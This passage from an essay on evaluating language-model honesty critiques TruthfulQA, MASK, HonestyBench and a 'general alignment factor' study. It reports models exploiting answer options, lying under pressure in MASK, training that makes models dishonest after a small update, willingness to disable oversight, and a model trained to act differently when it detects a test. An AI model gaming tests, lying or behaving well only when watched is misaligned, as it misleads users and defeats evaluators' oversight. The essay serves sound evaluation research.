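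The binary version still has surface cues. *judging by the cover* describes a logistic regression that separates that version's true answers from its false ones without using the question. The regression uses six features of an answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, its average token length and the variety of its words. Negation is a natural cue because the true answer to a question about a misconception often begins with a denial.

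These cues may help stronger models most. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without answer options, and found that reasoning models were especially good at exploiting the options. A baseline that never reads the question takes very little compute, and it could have exposed the problem when TruthfulQA first appeared. Similarly, an answer-length baseline could have exposed the bias in hallucination labels.

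### From truthfulness to honesty

Lin and colleagues described TruthfulQA as a measure of truthfulness and cited work that distinguishes truthfulness from honesty. They also noted how hard it would be to decide whether a model "knows" an answer that it fails to give. Correct answers don't establish honesty, because a dishonest model can give them when lying brings no advantage, and an honest model can give wrong answers by mistake. Researchers nevertheless came to use TruthfulQA to measure honesty, much as they had come to use ROUGE, a measure of coverage, to judge factual consistency.

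*When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026) measures "Honesty" on TruthfulQA by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. This product can be far higher than the share of answers that are both, because the easiest way to be truthful is to say nothing. Lin and colleagues report that 58.1% of answers from the best version of GPT-3 were truthful, 63.3% were informative and 21.4% were both, while the product is 36.8%. For the smallest UnifiedQA model, the product is 28.5%, but only 8.0% of answers were both.

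Kashyap and colleagues also train their models on half of TruthfulQA and test them on the other half. Lin and colleagues intended the benchmark for models that had seen none of its examples, and suspected that seeing examples would make models look more truthful than they are on real tasks. Training on half the questions could teach a model the style of the benchmark's true answers, including their denials and hedges, without making it more honest about anything else.

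In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study models that behave badly on many topics after training on narrow data. One of their four measures of misalignment is the error rate on the binary version of TruthfulQA. Training GPT-4.1 on unpopular aesthetic preferences raised its average over the four measures to 0.49. Further training to recognise its own writing brought the average down to 0.08 or less, but its TruthfulQA error was still 0.25. That error contributes 0.0625 to the average, so wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions made up more than three quarters of the remaining misalignment score. Tagade and colleagues also report each measure separately, so readers can see this.

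ROUGE still has a role in honesty research. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer honestly until a small further update and dishonestly afterwards. For honest examples, they kept the model's normal trivia answers that had a ROUGE score of 1.0. For dishonest examples, they told the model to lie and kept the answers that scored 0.

ROUGE is fairly reliable at these extremes. A perfect score on a short trivia answer nearly always means the answer is correct, and when a model is told to lie, an answer that shares no words with the reference is usually wrong. The bigger weakness is using correctness to judge honesty. An honest "I don't know" would fail the filter, and a perfect score does not show what the model believed.

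Bakman and colleagues measure honesty as accuracy, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. After one update on 32 harmless examples, the accuracy of a specially trained Llama model on TriviaQA fell from 0.549 to 0.062. Dishonesty is a plausible explanation, because the model had learned from deliberate lies and one small update is unlikely to erase so many facts. But its accuracy would be just as low if it had forgotten them.

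### Comparing statements with beliefs

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, set out to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They define a lie as a statement $S$ that differs from the model's belief $B$ and that the model makes in order to have someone accept it as true. It doesn't matter whether $B$ itself is true. Each example concerns one checkable proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and goes through four steps:

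1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to misstate the proposition.
2. The researchers ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief.
3. An LLM judge extracts what each response asserts about the proposition.
4. A program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief, and the belief with the truth.

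*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which uses MASK to measure honesty, describes six forms of this pressure. Some prompts create a situation that favours lying about a well-known fact, or give the model private facts and encourage it to tell the user something different. Others ask it to stand by an earlier falsehood, make up statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods or write disinformation.

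Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on 1,500 examples, 500 of which they keep private to detect overfitting. Ten leading models of early 2025 lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. None of the leading models they show was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases.

Across 27 models, training compute had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with the honesty score. This is good evidence that the honesty score does not just measure knowledge, since such a score would also have risen with compute. But the scoring rule could produce part of the negative correlation. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, and a model cannot lie on an example where it has no consistent belief. Suppose two models each lie half of the time when they hold a belief. If the smaller one has consistent beliefs in 60% of examples and the larger one in 90%,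 they lie in 30% and 45% of all examples, so the larger one looks less honest. Ren and colleagues found that larger models answer more consistently. They also calculate lie rates that exclude examples without a consistent belief, and these rates are fairer for comparing models of different sizes.

The same rule rewards evasion, as TruthfulQA does. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's honesty score is 73.4%, at least 27 points above its share of explicitly honest answers. The difference comes from cases in which it evaded the question, refused or had no consistent belief.

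Ren and colleagues checked the score in three ways. They labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic pipeline on 86.4%. They also asked GPT-4o, after it had left its assigned role, whether its statement had been true, and its replies matched the pipeline's verdict in 83.6% of the clear cases. An instruction to be honest raised the honesty scores of two older Llama models by 12.2% and 8.8%, as it should if the score measures honesty. The error rate of nearly 14% is small next to the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 2, but it is a reason not to put much weight on a difference of a point or two.

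MASK's content validity is more open to dispute. Ren and colleagues build the intent to mislead into the prompts and do not check for it in the response. They count only false statements, so a model can deceive by omission without penalty. Some prompts test whether a model lies to its user, and others whether it will write something that could mislead a third party. A model that drafts a false press statement for a user who knows the facts is helping with deception but not deceiving that user. Whether this belongs under honesty or harmfulness is debatable, and the answer affects how developers should respond to a low score.

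Another benchmark uses "honesty" for something else again. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, define it as knowing the limits of one's knowledge and expressing calibrated confidence. A model that reports 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Their benchmark, HonestyBench, combines ten question-answering datasets and about 70,000 test questions. An invented model's conduct on the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis shows how the three definitions differ:

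| What the model does | TruthfulQA | MASK | HonestyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the claim confidently whenever asked | False | Not a lie | Overconfident |
| Denies it when asked neutrally, but asserts it when told to sell hand cream | True | Lie | Well calibrated, if confident in the neutral answer |
| Always replies "No comment" | True but uninformative | Not a lie | Depends on its reported confidence |

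### One factor behind 37 behaviours

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested the alignment of 24 models on 904 scenarios. These cover 37 behaviours, grouped into honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (accepting human correction) and scheming. Many scenarios increase the pressure on the model over several turns. In one, a user with weak business figures cites experience at a startup accelerator to get the model to drop its criticism. Claude Opus 4.5 grades each conversation from 1 to 5.

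The two researchers checked both the scenarios and the judge with human raters. On a five-point scale, people gave a sample of 100 scenarios 4.10 for realism overall and 3.86 for plausibility. In a separate study, five people rated each of 50 conversations. The judge's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.84 with the average human score, and 84% of the judge's scores were within one point of that average.

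People and the judge agreed much less on the reasons. Each scenario lists specific faults, and the judge's choice of faults matched the human majority with an F1 of only 0.11. Unclear wording could explain this, since the wording of a criterion can greatly change an LLM judge's verdicts. Another possible explanation is that people and the judge both form an overall impression first and then look for reasons. In either case, the overall score is better supported than any claim about what a model did wrong.

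Petrova and Burden then analysed the models' average scores on the 37 behaviours. Scores on different behaviours had an average correlation of 0.54. In a principal component analysis, which summarises most of the variation using a few underlying dimensions, the first dimension explained 60.2% of the variation and the second explained 7.8%. Petrova and Burden compare the first dimension to the *g* factor in intelligence research, which reflects people's tendency to do similarly well on different mental tests.

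Their evidence for the factor includes a Cronbach's alpha of 0.978, a measure of how consistently a set of items measures the same thing. But alpha largely restates the average correlation $\bar r$. For $k$ standardised items,

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

With 37 behaviours and an average correlation of 0.54, this gives 0.977. Even an average correlation of 0.2 would give 0.90, because there are so many behaviours. The size of the first component also follows largely from the average correlation, so the two figures are not independent support for a single factor.

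The correlations are real but have more than one possible explanation. One is that a general trait makes a model that resists pressure to lie also tend to accept correction and refuse to manipulate. If so, training on one behaviour could improve others, and a few well-chosen tests could replace the rest, as Petrova and Burden suggest.

The shared method could also produce a common factor. One judge graded every behaviour on one scale, so a bias toward a model's style would raise all its scores. Suppose that the 37 behaviours were unrelated and that true differences between models had a variance of 1 on each. If the judge's bias added a variance of $h$ to every behaviour, any two behaviours would have a correlation of $h/(1+h)$. To reach 0.54, $h$ would have to be 1.17, so the bias would have to vary more between models than the behaviour itself. Given how well the judge agrees with people,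 that seems too large for bias to explain the whole factor. A smaller bias could still inflate it, and people may share that bias if they also favour fluent, considerate answers. The human check is too small to test this, because 50 conversations spread over 24 models would give only about two per model.

Developers are a third possible cause of these correlations. A company that invests heavily in safety training probably works on many behaviours at once, which would make them correlate even if they were separate inside the model. Petrova and Burden acknowledge this possibility. In summarisation, copying predicted faithfulness across a wide range of systems, but not among those that were both faithful and abstractive. A few alignment tests could likewise predict results on the rest today and stop doing so once a developer trains specifically on those tests.

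There is some experimental evidence against treating alignment as a single trait. When Tagade and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on correct financial or medical advice before training it on harmful data, it became less willing to disable oversight but gave more wrong answers on TruthfulQA. Training it on general-knowledge questions had the opposite effects. TruthfulQA partly measures knowledge, so the split could be between knowledge and alignment rather than between two kinds of alignment. Still, experiments that change one behaviour and observe the others can test the single-trait explanation much more directly than correlations across finished models.

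### Is the factor capability?

Petrova and Burden also compared their general factor with a published index of model capability. The correlation across 19 models was 0.72, so capability accounts for about 52% of the variation in the factor. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.39 to 0.88, which means the share could be anywhere from 16% to 78%. Their statement that nearly half of the variation remains unexplained is therefore a rough estimate.

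MASK's honesty score falls with training compute, while the general alignment factor rises with capability. These results are hard to compare and do not contradict each other, because the studies used different models and measures of scale, and only about a quarter of the 904 scenarios concern honesty. But they show that whether more capable models are more honest may depend on the benchmark.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* proposes a way to separate scale from other causes. Ordinary factor models explain benchmark scores by hidden capabilities plus measurement error, without using model size. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so the strongest factor tends to become a stand-in for size. Models based on scaling laws, which predict performance from size, ignore measurement error instead. The proposal combines the two. In simplified form, model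 $i$ has a capability $\theta_i$ that depends on its size, and its score on benchmark $j$ depends on that capability:

$$\theta_i = g(\text{size}_i) + \delta_i \qquad\qquad x_{ij} = \lambda_j\,\theta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the part of the capability that size does not explain, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the benchmark reflects the capability, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is measurement error. On results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark scores, this approach removed a dominant factor that appeared to represent size. It also predicted scores on new benchmarks better than the scaling-law approach.

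Those benchmarks measure capabilities, but the same idea could apply to alignment scores, where $\delta_i$ would be the part worth studying. An obstacle is that developers rarely publish the sizes of closed models, and 11 of the 24 models that Petrova and Burden tested are closed. A capability index could replace size, but it would add its own measurement error.

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed separating a trait from the method of measuring it by measuring several traits, each with several methods. If honesty is a distinct trait, two different tests of honesty should agree more closely than tests of honesty and corrigibility that share a judge. Petrova and Burden measure many behaviours, but with essentially one method. Running MASK on the same 24 models would add a second method for honesty, but MASK also relies on an LLM judge, so adding a third method with human graders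 would be better still.

### Where the analogy breaks

Honesty is harder to check than faithfulness. Two people who disagree about a summary can look in the source for a sentence that supports it, but no such text records what a model believes. MASK infers beliefs from the model's neutral answers, which come from the same model whose honesty is in question. If a model makes the same false statement with and without pressure, MASK counts it as a sincere belief. Consistency is evidence of belief, but Ren and colleagues acknowledge that it remains debatable whether language models have beliefs in the human sense.

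The older summarisation systems also had no way to behave well only when someone was testing them. Training on a metric could distort their outputs, but the distortion would show up in the outputs generally. A current model may recognise a test from its wording and behave differently in it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, analyses this case formally. Let $\theta$ and $\theta'$ be two hypotheses about how a model behaves in all situations, and let $P_\theta(D)$ be the probability of observing the results $D$ in a test if $\theta$ is true. If

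$$P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta'}(D) \quad\text{for every possible } D,$$

the test cannot distinguish the two, however often someone repeats it. A model that is always honest and one that is honest only when it detects a test satisfy this condition if the detection never fails.

The result holds only if some signal of the test reaches the model and the model can act on it. Santos-Grueiro shows that such models can exist by training a small Llama model to comply when a prompt explicitly signals an evaluation and to behave differently when the signal is only implicit. This doesn't show how common such behaviour is in models that nobody trained for it. Bad test results are still informative, because a lie on MASK shows that the model will lie in at least one situation. A clean record is weaker evidence that it won't lie elsewhere.

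Benchmark designers can make tests harder to recognise. Ren and colleagues avoided placeholder names such as "John Doe" and "ABC Company", which could reveal that nothing real was at stake. Petrova and Burden's realism ratings serve a similar purpose, but they measure whether people find the scenarios realistic, and a model may detect cues that people miss. Models averaged 4.83 out of 5 on their scenarios about evaluation awareness, but a model that concealed its awareness could score just as well, so the scores do not show whether models recognised the tests.

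Predictive evidence would help most here because it comes from outside the test. Petrova and Burden list comparing their scores with incident reports and user complaints as future work. That comparison would need to account for how many people use each model and what they use it for, since a widely used model will attract more complaints than a less used one with the same failure rate. It would also miss successful lies, because users who believe a lie have no reason to report it.
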